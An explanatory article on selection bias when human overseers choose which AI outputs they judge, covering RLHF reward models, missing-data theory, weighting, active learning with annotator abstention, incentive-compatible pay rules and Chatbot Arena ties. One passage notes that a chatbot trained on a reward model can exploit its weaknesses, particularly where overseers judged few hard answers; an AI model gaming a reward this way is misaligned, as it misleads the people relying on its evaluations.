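# Selection bias when human overseers choose which cases they evaluate

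## How unjudged cases distort what is learned from the judged ones

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone examines differ systematically from the cases they want to learn about. It can enter AI development when the people who judge a system's output choose which cases to judge. Suppose a company pays an annotator to rate its chatbot's answers, and one of them is a 1,500-word answer about pension law that would take most of an hour to check. The annotator skips it and rates the next answer, which names the capital of Peru, in ten seconds. By evening the annotator has rated many short factual answers and hardly any long legal ones, so the company has learned mostly about how well its chatbot answers short factual questions.

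Real labelling tools let labellers skip cases. *PRM800K*, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains 800,000 human verdicts on single steps of mathematical solutions. One recorded outcome is "give_up", which means the labeller got stuck, because the problem was taking too long or the instructions were unclear, and moved on to the next problem.

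An overseer is a person whose judgement developers use to train or test an AI system. Overseers include annotators, users who press a thumbs-up button, and red-teamers, who try to provoke a system into misbehaving. An overseer abstains, or skips, when they see an item but give no judgement. Coverage is the share of items, or of kinds of item, that receive a judgement.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

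Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual route from human opinion to a chatbot's behaviour. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then take a language model, remove its final output layer and fit in its place a component that produces a single number. They train the result, called a reward model, to give higher numbers to the answers that people preferred. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

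P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all n comparisons. In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

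The average in the middle stage includes only the n comparisons that annotators made, so the pairs they skipped add nothing to it. In the last stage, however, the reward model scores answers to whatever prompts the engineers supply, including the kinds that annotators tend to avoid, and its scores for those are extrapolations. Liu and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained this way can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better, which is why engineers add the penalty. Such weaknesses can arise when annotators judge too few long or difficult answers.

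### Three kinds of missing judgement

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let Y be the judgement that an overseer would give to an item if obliged to judge it, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Let R be 1 if the item receives a judgement and 0 if it does not. The response probability p, also called the propensity, is the chance that R equals 1 for a given item. (Overseers also make mistakes, but that is a separate problem, and the arithmetic below treats Y as accurate.)

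Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin defined "missing at random" but never mentioned "missing completely at random", and that later writers have used "missing at random" for two slightly different conditions.

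Judgements are missing completely at random when p does not depend on the item or its true label. Suppose the company shuffles the queue and the annotator's shift ends with 320 items left. Chance alone decided which items were left, so the company loses only some precision. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) uses a formal definition in which the pattern of missing values has the same distribution whatever values the data take.

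Judgements are missing at random when p depends only on features that the company has on record, and not on Y once those features are known. For example, annotators may skip long answers more often than short ones, while the company logs the length of every answer. The condition holds if good and bad answers of equal length are equally likely to be judged. The name is unfortunate because the gaps in this example follow an obvious pattern. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), Rubin's version of the condition is the weakest simple one under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct inferences. Before 1976, analysts commonly assumed that gaps arose entirely by chance.

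Judgements are missing not at random when p depends on Y itself, even among items with the same recorded features. For example, an annotator might skip a long proof because they sense an error but cannot find it, though they would have rated a sound proof of the same length. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) describes the counterpart in surveys, where the quantity the researcher wants to measure is itself a cause of nonresponse.

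Rules for cleaning data can produce the same pattern after the overseers have done their work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They gave annotators the option "neither response is valid" and removed every item on which at least one annotator chose it. They also removed items on which annotators disagreed strongly. There are sensible reasons for both rules, but they remove the items where both answers looked bad to someone or where the better answer was hard to pick.

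Whether judgements are missing at random or missing not at random depends partly on what the company records. If annotators skip difficult items and the company has recorded difficulty, the judgements are missing at random. Without that record, the same skipping leaves them missing not at random, because difficult answers are also worse on average and the analyst can no longer adjust for difficulty.

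### The bias of the naive average

Suppose a chatbot has written 1,000 answers. Half are easy to check, and 450 of those 500 are good. The other 500 are hard to check, and only 200 of them are good. The true share of good answers is therefore 65%. Overseers judge 480 of the easy answers, 432 of them good, and 200 of the hard ones, 80 of them good. They judge every one of these correctly and find 512 good answers among 680, so the naive average is 75.3%, which is 10.3 percentage points too high.

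A short derivation shows where the error comes from. Each item enters the judged set with probability p, so the judged set contains, on average, as many items as the sum of all the p's, and as many good ones as the sum of all the products pY. With many items, the naive average comes close to the ratio of these two sums, which is also the ratio of the two means:

naive average ≈ mean(pY) / mean(p)

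By the definition of covariance, mean(pY) equals Cov(Y, p) + mean(Y) × mean(p). Substituting this and subtracting the true mean leaves

bias ≈ Cov(Y, p) / mean(p)

In the example, p is 0.96 for easy answers and 0.40 for hard ones, with a mean of 0.68. The mean of Y is 0.65 and the mean of pY is 0.512, so the covariance of p and Y is 0.512 − 0.65 × 0.68 = 0.07. Dividing the covariance by the mean of p, 0.07 / 0.68, gives the 10.3 points.

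*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* credits Bethlehem's 1988 work with the link between bias and this covariance. Because of this link, low coverage alone does not cause bias. If overseers judged a tenth of the answers, and good and bad answers were equally likely to be judged, the covariance and the bias would both be zero. When the covariance is not zero, low coverage makes the bias larger because the mean of p is in the denominator.

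Collecting more data of the same sort does not help either. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a companion formula from Meng (2018), in which N is the number of all items and n the number judged:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of Y, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between Y and R. For the 1,000 answers, σ is 0.477, the square root is 0.686 and ρ is 0.31, which again multiply to 10.3 points. The formula includes the ratio of unjudged to judged items but not their total number, so a company that collected a million answers with the same coverage and the same overseer habits would still be off by 10.3 points.

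If someone picks n answers at random and has them all judged, the expected squared error of their average is about σ²/n, or 0.2275/n. That matches the squared bias of the naive average, 0.0106, when n is about 21. So 680 judgements on answers that overseers chose estimate overall quality about as accurately as 21 judgements on answers picked at random.

### Weighting by response probability

If the company knows which answers were hard to check, it can correct the average by weighting the judged answers. Overseers judged 40% of the hard answers, so each judged one gets a weight of 1/0.40 = 2.5 and represents itself plus 1.5 unjudged hard answers. Each judged easy answer gets a weight of 1/0.96, or about 1.04. The 80 good hard answers then count as 200 and the 432 good easy ones as 450, for a total of 650 and an estimate of 65%.

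This method, inverse-propensity weighting, is unbiased because an item contributes Y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × Y/p = Y. *On application of a response propensity model to estimation from web samples* (2019) describes the version for surveys, where analysts have to estimate p from background facts about everyone in the sample. It also describes a refinement that adds predictions of Y from a second model and remains unbiased if either model is right. Engineers can use the same weights to train a model as well as to compute an average.

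The features used to compute the weights have to be related to both which cases overseers skip and how good the answers are. If answer quality were unrelated to the day of the week, weighting by day would leave the 75.3% figure unchanged.

Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of item must have had some chance of being judged. If overseers had skipped all 500 hard answers, there would be no judged hard answers to scale up, and the formula would divide by zero. Some labelling rules deliberately exclude whole kinds of item. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators had to flag, and leave unrated, any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and any task that called for a response of more than 2,000 words. Annotators outside the coding group also had to flag tasks involving non-trivial code, but code was still covered because Wang and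 colleagues had a separate pool of annotators with software experience. They had no such pool for medical advice. A reward model trained on these comparisons may still score medical answers sensibly, by analogy with other subjects, but reweighting the dataset cannot show whether it does.

### When overseers also avoid bad answers

Suppose overseers still judge 200 hard answers but tend to avoid those that look wrong, so 120 of the 200 are good. They judge 60% of the good hard answers and only 27% of the bad ones. The naive average rises to 552 out of 680, or 81.2%. Weighting by difficulty scales the 120 good hard answers up to 300, giving an estimate of 750 in 1,000, or 75%. That is closer to the true rate than the naive figure but still 10 points too high.

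The method fails because it gives every hard answer the same weight. With separate weights for good and bad hard answers, 1/0.60 and 1/0.27, the estimate would return to 65%. But to calculate those weights, the company would have to know how many of the skipped answers were bad, which is what it is trying to find out. A reward model trained on these judgements would learn that hard-to-check answers are good 60% of the time, when only 40% are. It would still score easy answers higher on average, since 90% of those are good, but it would score hard answers too high, and reinforcement learning would discourage them less than it should.

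In *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics paper, Sverchkov notes that most corrections for survey nonresponse assume that data are missing at random. Sverchkov adds that this assumption is false in many practical situations, because the chance of a response often depends on the outcome even after the analyst has accounted for all the recorded data.

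An analyst can compute worst-case bounds, also called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, without assuming anything about how overseers chose which answers to skip. Counting all 320 unjudged answers as bad gives 552 good answers in 1,000, and counting them all as good gives 872, so the true share of good answers lies between 55.2% and 87.2%. The range is 32 points wide because overseers left 32% of the answers unjudged, so more data at the same coverage will not narrow it. Adding assumptions about how overseers skip answers will narrow it, but those assumptions may be wrong.

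| | Overseers skip by difficulty alone | Overseers also avoid bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers among the 200 judged hard ones | 80 | 120 |
| Naive average | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 65% | 75% |
| Worst-case bounds | 51.2% to 83.2% | 55.2% to 87.2% |
| True share of good answers | 65% | 65% |

Even a careful analyst cannot tell from the judgements which column applies. The right-hand column shows why. The company sees 500 hard answers, 200 of them judged and 120 of those good. Overseers who avoid bad answers would leave that record if 40% of all hard answers were good. Overseers who skip without regard to quality would leave the same counts if 60% of all hard answers were good, and then the weighted figure of 75% would be correct. No test on the 680 judgements can separate these two possibilities, because they differ only in the 300 hard answers that nobody judged.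 This is what statisticians mean when they call Rubin's condition untestable, as *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* does, and it is also why Meng's ρ cannot be estimated from the judged cases alone.

Voluntary judgements, however many there are, cannot show whether overseers skipped items because of their quality. A random audit can, because the company selects some of the skipped items at random and has someone judge them. If it audited 50 of the 300 unjudged hard answers, it should find about 30 good ones if overseers had skipped without regard to quality, and about 13 if they had been avoiding judging bad answers. Fifty judgements would therefore be enough to tell which explanation is right.

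### What it costs to force a judgement

An audit requires someone to judge cases that others preferred to skip, and people often skip for good reasons. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contract workers who rate Google's Gemini chatbot. Under earlier guidelines, they were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they had to rate the parts they understood and note what they did not know. One worker objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

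A good deal of survey research supports the worker's objection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, review six decades of findings that people answer questions they have no view on, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option shifts the distribution of answers dramatically. If developers treat such empty answers as preferences, they train the reward model on noise as though it were signal. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that about a fifth of the pairs of near-identical prompts they examined had scores at least 15 points apart.

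Suppose the company in the 1,000-answer example forbids skipping, and its overseers had been skipping by difficulty alone. They now judge the remaining 20 easy answers correctly and guess at random on the 300 hard ones. The overall average comes out at about 68%, much closer to the true 65% than the 75.3% measured with skipping. But about 150 of the 500 labels on hard answers are now wrong, and all of these errors go into the reward model. A company that only wants to know how good its chatbot is might accept them, but one that wants to train on the labels probably should not, particularly if difficulty is on record and weighting would have recovered the 65% without guessing.

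Requiring overseers to judge a case does not guarantee that they will read it carefully. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read when comparing two answers, found that annotators tend to skip the latter part of a response. They did not disagree with one another more when they read less, but they can easily miss an error near the end of a long answer, and the recorded judgement will look ordinary. Survey organisations have had a similar problem with reluctant households. A US National Academies report on nonresponse cites research suggesting that efforts to raise response can lower the quality of the data, and warns that extraordinary efforts may even increase the bias of some estimates.

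Some cases go unjudged to spare overseers strain. Under the new Gemini guidelines, raters could still skip harmful material that requires special consent forms. Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts and answers with profanity, illegal content or stereotypes before any annotator saw them, and they give this as the reason they foresaw no particular risk to annotators. The filtered material had a response probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct for its absence.

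## Annotators who may decline to label an item

*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset for which ten paid freelancers sorted 3,000 complaints about financial products into six categories, such as mortgage, student loan and debt collection. Annotators who were unsure could enter 0 instead of a category, and on average they did so for 7.9% of the complaints. Every complaint already had a benchmark category, so researchers know the right answer even for the ones that annotators skipped.

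In one complaint, a borrower objected that a car-finance company kept phoning them at work. The benchmark category is "vehicle loan or lease", which three annotators chose. Three others chose debt collection, one chose student loan and three entered 0. They had good reason to hesitate, since the complaint concerns both a car loan and how the company was collecting it.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, reused these annotations to study which annotators skip which complaints. They dropped one complaint that had no text, which left 2,999. Individual annotators answered between about 75% and about 97% of them. The paper measures a complaint's difficulty by the entropy of a classifier's predictions, −Σ τₖ log τₖ, where τₖ is the probability the classifier gives category k. Entropy is zero when one category has probability 1 and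 largest when all six are equally likely. Annotators answered 97.2% of the time for the tenth of complaints with the lowest entropy and 82.7% for the tenth with the highest.

This skew is mild, because the hardest tenth of the complaints supplies about 9% of the labels instead of 10%. Suppose the response rate falls evenly between those two extremes, and a classifier's accuracy falls evenly from 95% on the easiest tenth to 45% on the hardest. By the covariance formula, accuracy measured on the answered complaints would be about 0.8 percentage points too high, compared with 10.3 points in the example of the 1,000 chatbot answers.

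### Asking about the items that people skip

The damage can be greater when a developer also chooses which items to send to annotators. Labels cost money, so engineers often use active learning, in which an algorithm picks the items to be labeled. A common rule, entropy sampling, picks the items for which the current classifier's predictions have the highest entropy. If annotators find the same items hard, much of the budget goes on items they decline to label.

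Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan simulated an extreme case in which an annotator labels about 86% of completely clear-cut items but only 16% of those on the borderline between two categories. The annotator answered only about a fifth of the 900 queries chosen by entropy sampling. The resulting classifier made nearly twice as many avoidable errors as one trained on items picked at random.

An obvious fix is to multiply the value of each label by the chance of getting it, so that the algorithm requests fewer labels for items the annotator will probably skip. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan go further and treat abstention as evidence. Suppose each item has a single score, and some true cutoff on that score separates two categories. An annotator answers readily when the score is far from 0.3 and often skips when it is close. An analyst who believes that people skip borderline items can guess that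 the cutoff is near 0.3 before seeing any labels.

To turn this into a model, let x be the recorded features of an item and Y its true category. The classifier has parameters θ, which fix where the boundaries between categories lie. The annotator's habits have parameters η of their own. When the algorithm asks about an item, the annotator responds with probability p(x; θ, η). In the simplest version,

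log(p / (1 − p)) = η₀ + η₁ × U(x; θ)

where U is the entropy. A negative η₁ means that the annotator skips uncertain items more often. For the complaints, the researchers added a term for the length of the text.

The model then has two ways in which a query can inform the analyst:

information from a query = p × J + p(1 − p) × qqᵀ

J is the information about θ that a label would bring, and the analyst gets it only with probability p. The other term is the information in whether the annotator responds at all, where the vector q measures how much the log-odds of a response change with small changes in the parameters. As long as q stays bounded, this term vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, because an analyst who already knows whether someone will respond learns nothing from seeing whether they do.

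The analyst does not know η and has to estimate it from the same responses, so some of the apparent information about the classifier is information about the annotator. A skip might mean that the item is near a boundary, or only that this annotator skips a lot. The model therefore subtracts any information that changes in η could explain equally well. It then weights the rest by its effect on classification errors, because greater precision about θ matters little if it does not help to locate a boundary. Each item's score is the sum of the label's value and the response's value, and the algorithm sends the annotator the items with the highest scores.

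The skips most informative about the position of the decision boundary often come from items some distance to either side of it, not from the most uncertain items. Entropy peaks at the boundary and is flat at the peak, so a small shift in the boundary hardly changes how likely the annotator is to skip an item lying exactly on it. The items should also vary in difficulty, because otherwise an analyst could not tell an annotator who skips hard items from one who skips everything at the same rate.

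### Why missing at random is not enough

In this model the chance of a response depends on x and not on Y once x is known, so the judgements are missing at random. It might seem that an analyst could therefore forget the skipped items and fit the classifier to the rest. To see what that would lose, consider what each query contributes to the likelihood, the function that a statistician maximises to estimate the parameters:

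if the annotator answers: p(x; θ, η) × P(Y | x; θ)

if the annotator skips: 1 − p(x; θ, η)

Because p contains θ here, a skipped item makes some positions of the boundary more likely than others. If p did not contain θ, p and 1 − p would be constants when estimating θ, and the analyst could drop them and the skipped items without changing the estimate. Rubin's 1976 argument for ignoring the cause of the gaps needs both judgements to be missing at random and the parameters that govern the gaps to be separate from those being estimated.

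Breaking the separateness condition does less harm than breaking the other. If the classifier has the right form, an analyst who uses only the answered items will still approach the correct θ as the data grow, but will need more labels to get as close as one who also uses the skips. Using the skips adds a risk, however. An annotator may skip complaints because they are dull or mention a bank the annotator dislikes. If the analyst models those skips as signs of borderline content, the estimated boundary will shift towards them, an error that ignoring the skips would have avoided. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan acknowledge that an observed link between skipping and difficulty does not establish that their formula for the link is right, and they leave open how well the method works when the formula is wrong.

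### What the abstentions were worth

To test the method on human behaviour, the researchers replayed the complaints data. For each annotator separately, they began with 300 randomly chosen queries, then used each rule to choose up to 600 more in batches of 50. The algorithm received no label for complaints the annotator had skipped; for the rest, it received the benchmark category, even if the annotator had chosen a different one. The table gives the classifier's error on complaints held back for testing, averaged over the ten annotators and 30 repetitions.

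| Rule for choosing queries | 150 queries | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Entropy sampling | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Reduce errors, assuming that every label comes back | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Reduce errors, allowing for missing labels | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Reduce errors, also learning from abstentions | 25.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

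Plain entropy sampling had the lowest error at the smallest budget, by more than a percentage point, and was still slightly ahead at 300 queries. It did not degrade as it had in the simulation, probably because these annotators labeled even the hardest complaints more than 80% of the time. The rule that learns from abstentions had the lowest error at 450 and 600 queries. At 600, its error was 0.12 percentage points lower than that of the rule that only allows for missing labels, a difference of about one complaint in a test set of roughly 900. That difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the lead over entropy sampling is not. When the researchers analyzed each annotator separately, only one of the ten showed a clear improvement.

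Even this small gain may not come from the abstentions. The two rules also differ in how they add up the information from earlier queries, and the replay does not separate the effects. A simulation does, because the researchers removed only the response term from the scores. With moderately selective skipping and 900 queries, including the response term cut avoidable errors by 23%, or about one fewer error in 9,000 items. In the five other simulated settings where skipping carried information, the full rule also did better on average, but by too little to rule out chance. A developer with annotators like these ten would gain very little from modelling their abstentions, and with a small budget would do better with entropy sampling.

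Two of the assumptions are important for real annotation. The first is that returned labels are correct, which is why the replay used the benchmark categories. The annotators' labels agreed with the benchmark about 79% of the time, and on 36 of the 3,000 complaints all the annotators were wrong. The second is that the judgements are missing at random. The most common mistake Totakura and colleagues found in these data was filing complaints about prepaid or debit cards under bank accounts. If people who hesitate between the two categories skip the card complaints more often, even among complaints with the same recorded features, the judgements are missing not at random and the model no longer applies.

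### Learning the annotator's habits separately

*Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that starts with a probability distribution over possible classifiers and another over possible patterns of abstention. A returned label updates both. A skip updates only the second, because the method treats the classifier and the abstention pattern as independent. The algorithm learns from skips which items to avoid sending to that annotator.

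The choice of the next item has an odd feature. If a is the estimated chance that the annotator will skip an item and P(y) the current probability of each label, one version of the method picks the item with the highest value of

1 − a² − (1 − a)² × Σ P(y)²

With two equally likely labels, an item that the annotator is sure to answer scores 0.50, while one with a one-in-three chance of a skip scores 0.67. The second scores higher because the formula counts what a query reveals about the annotator as well as about the labels. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, on average, this version narrows down the possible combinations of labels and skips at least 63% as much as the best possible strategy could. However, a strategy can narrow these down well without producing an accurate classifier.

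They tested the method on forum posts, with simulated annotators who always skipped a fixed share of the items. How well it did depended on which items those were:

- When the annotator skipped posts unrelated to the task, the method beat both random choice and ordinary active learning once abstention exceeded 40%.
- When the annotator skipped the easiest posts, it worked well above 50%.
- When the annotator skipped the hardest posts, it helped only between 20% and 40%.

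The last pattern most resembles the complaints data, where annotators skipped 7.9% of items on average. At that rate, the benefit of learning a person's habits would probably not have justified the queries the method needs to learn them. The method did much better when the researchers supplied a good estimate of the abstention pattern at the start, and in the hard-item case it then beat all the alternatives. A company that has employed the same annotators for months could get such an estimate from its own logs.

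### The confidence at which it pays to answer

These methods treat an annotator's willingness to answer as fixed, but an employer can change it through pay. Totakura and colleagues offered 4 cents an item, and the full $120 only to people who completed all 3,000. A right label, a wrong label and a 0 all earned the same, so only conscientiousness discouraged workers from guessing or from entering 0 without reading the complaint.

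Now let a correct answer earn 1 unit and a wrong one cost L units, with nothing gained or lost by skipping. An annotator who is right with probability c expects to earn c − (1 − c)L by answering. That is more than zero when c(1 + L) is greater than L, so it pays to answer only if

c > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns (L = 1), 75% when L is 3, and 90% when L is 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a blind guess is worth making. An employer who wants people to answer only when their confidence is at least T can set L = T / (1 − T). The same arithmetic applies to anyone on these terms, including a debate judge who is paid to abstain when unsure.

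There are two practical obstacles. Online labour platforms generally let employers pay workers but not fine them, and employers do not know the right answers to most of the questions, or they would not be asking. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, get round both. They mix a few questions with known answers, called gold-standard questions, in with the rest without saying which they are. Each worker starts with a small bonus, which the employer adjusts according to the gold-standard questions alone:

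- A correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T.
- A skip leaves it as it is.
- A wrong answer reduces it to zero, whatever else the worker got right.

With T at 50% and three gold-standard questions, a bonus of 10 cents doubles with each correct answer and can reach 80 cents. A worker with a current bonus of b keeps b by skipping and expects c × b/T by answering, so answering gives the higher expected bonus only when c exceeds T. Answering risks b to gain b(1/T − 1), so the possible loss is T / (1 − T) times the possible gain, as in the formula above. Since any question might be a gold-standard one, the worker should apply the same threshold to all of them.

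### Why one wrong answer costs everything

Shah and Zhou prove that no rule gentler than losing the whole bonus for a single mistake meets two modest requirements. The first is that workers do best by answering exactly when their confidence exceeds T. The second, which Shah and Zhou call "no free lunch", is that a worker who gets every attempted gold-standard question wrong receives only the minimum payment, taken here as zero.

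The proof starts from a worker whose confidence in one question is exactly T. That worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any fixed set of results on the other questions,

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

The no-free-lunch requirement sets the pay at zero for a worker who answers one gold-standard question wrongly and skips the rest. If the worker also attempts one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation is still zero, and payments cannot be negative, so the pay must be zero whether the new answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step for each remaining question shows that one mistake always reduces the bonus to zero. For a worker with no mistakes, the middle term therefore drops out, and a correct answer pays 1/T times as much as a skip, which is the multiplication rule.

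Double or Nothing also pays little to people who do not try. The more familiar scheme adds up a reward for each question, with full marks for a correct answer and a fraction T of them for a skip, and it produces the same threshold. With the same 80-cent maximum and three two-option gold-standard questions, that scheme would pay an average of 40 cents to someone who guesses at random and 40 cents to someone who skips everything. Under Double or Nothing, the guesser would average 10 cents and the skipper would get 10. Shah and Zhou show that the payment for skipping everything cannot be zero, because a worker who is unsure of every question would then have nothing to lose by guessing.

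A 2013 experiment tested the Double or Nothing rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The nine tasks included recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurred text. For each task, 35 workers could not skip questions and earned a fixed bonus for each correct gold-standard answer. Another 35 could skip and were paid under the Double or Nothing rule, and a further 35 could also state how sure they were. The error rate on attempted questions was much lower with skipping than without it, and the total cost was about the same or lower in most tasks.

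Skipping leaves fewer answers, which could have made the overall results worse, so Shah and Zhou also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The error was lower with skipping in most cases, and lower by half or more in many. But workers who could skip were also paid under a different rule, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pay rule and how much might have come from the "I'm not sure" button alone. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, and they did not expect workers to fully understand an unfamiliar bonus scheme in a few minutes for a few cents.

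### What pay cannot fix

Pay can encourage annotators to skip honestly, but honest skipping still removes the hard items. Suppose an annotator has 1,000 two-option questions and judges their own confidence perfectly. They are 95% confident on 600 questions, 70% on 300 and 55% on 100. If they answer only when their confidence is at least 50%, they answer every question and get 83.5% right. Raising the threshold to 60% removes the 100 hardest questions and increases accuracy to 86.7%. At 75%, they answer only the 600 easiest questions, with 95% accuracy. The labels look better as the threshold rises, but they cover fewer of the questions the employer wanted answered.

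A scheme that works perfectly makes each annotator skip every question on which their confidence falls below a threshold. The probability that the annotator answers those questions is then zero, which violates positivity and leaves an analyst with no answers from that annotator to weight. The looser flat-pay arrangement for the complaints was better in this respect, because annotators skipped the hardest complaints somewhat more often than the rest but still answered most of them, so an analyst could give those answers extra weight. Using several annotators helps because people are unsure about different things, but the labels on a hard item will then come from whoever felt most confident about it, and confident annotators can be wrong.

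Totakura and colleagues' other data suggest that workers' confidence can differ widely from their accuracy. When nine freelancers sorted film plots into four genres, their labels matched the benchmark only 56.5% of the time, but they skipped just 3% of the plots. They skipped less than the people who sorted the complaints, although they were wrong about twice as often. This may be partly because genre is to some extent a matter of opinion. Still, a payment rule depends on how sure workers feel, so under a 75% threshold, a worker who feels 80% sure of answers that are right 55% of the time will keep answering. In Shah and Zhou's simulations, skipping still improved the results when confidence differed from true accuracy by random amounts, but they did not simulate consistently overconfident workers.

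The method also needs questions with definite answers. An employer can check whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, but much of the feedback used to train chatbots is opinion about which of two replies is better, and many of these pairs have no agreed answer to put in a gold standard.

Asking workers how confident they are yields labels for some hard questions they would otherwise skip, and marks those labels as less certain. In the version where workers could mark an answer as "moderately sure" or "absolutely sure", a wrong answer given with less confidence reduced the bonus without eliminating it, and the answers given with more confidence were more often correct. Workers could still skip when they had no idea. Shah and Zhou point out that workers skip harder questions more often, so methods for combining the answers should take this into account. They suggest using the skips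 to identify hard questions and passing those to an expert or to more workers, which costs extra but gets judgements on the items that the first group left out.

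## Chatbot Arena: voters who choose the prompt and may call a tie

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, write their own questions, unlike the freelancers who sorted financial complaints from a list that someone else had compiled. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed language models answer it side by side. The visitor can choose either answer, declare a tie, reject both as bad, or leave without voting. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after a vote. Its founders described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and the ranking computed from the votes has become one of the most widely quoted measures of chatbot quality.

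### Who votes, on what, and which votes count

The ranking depends on who visits, what they ask, whether they vote, and which votes the analysts keep.

Chatbot Arena's visitors select themselves, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that they lean towards software developers. The mix has also changed over time, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes studied.

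Visitors ask about whatever interests them. One released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so nobody can paste in a long contract for review.

The public log contains only comparisons that ended in a vote, so outside analysts cannot work out the probability that a comparison gets a vote, which they need for inverse-propensity weighting. Some voters may barely have read the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking. Nobody knows what share of real votes are this careless.

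The site's operators try to block bots, look for addresses with unusual voting patterns, limit how often one address can vote in a day, and remove repeats of the most common prompts. They also have to decide what to do with votes that have no winner. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's log of 1.8 million votes, 18.7% were ties, and in another 17.0% the voter judged both answers bad.

### What happens when analysts drop the ties

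Arena's ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, as most reward models do. The effect of ties is easiest to see if each chatbot i has a strength λᵢ, equal to e raised to the power of its score:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

The odds that i wins are then λᵢ/λⱼ, so a chatbot with twice its opponent's strength should win two votes for every one it loses. Arena displays strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 120-point lead means odds of two to one.

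This formula does not allow for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena's analysts count each tie as half a win for each side and have suggested dropping ties instead. Whether dropping them is safe depends on why people call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classical models with different implications.

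Rao and Kupper, in 1967, reasoned that judges cannot always perceive a small difference. In their model, a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + νλⱼ)

Here ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Davidson, in 1970, wanted the odds among decisive votes to stay at λᵢ/λⱼ, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

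P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

Swapping i and j in Davidson's formula changes only the numerator, so the odds among the remaining votes are always λᵢ/λⱼ. In Rao and Kupper's formula the denominator changes too, and the odds become

(λᵢ/λⱼ) × (λⱼ + νλᵢ) / (λᵢ + νλⱼ)

The second factor is greater than 1 whenever i is the stronger chatbot, and it approaches ν as the gap widens. Dropping ties therefore exaggerates every gap. The table shows both models for chatbots with strengths of 2 and 1. To make 30% of votes ties in each model, ν is 2 for Rao and Kupper and about 0.45 for Davidson.

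| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger chatbot wins | 50% | 46.7% |
| Weaker chatbot wins | 20% | 23.3% |
| Tie | 30% | 30% |
| True odds | 2 | 2 |
| Odds after dropping ties | 2.5 | 2 |
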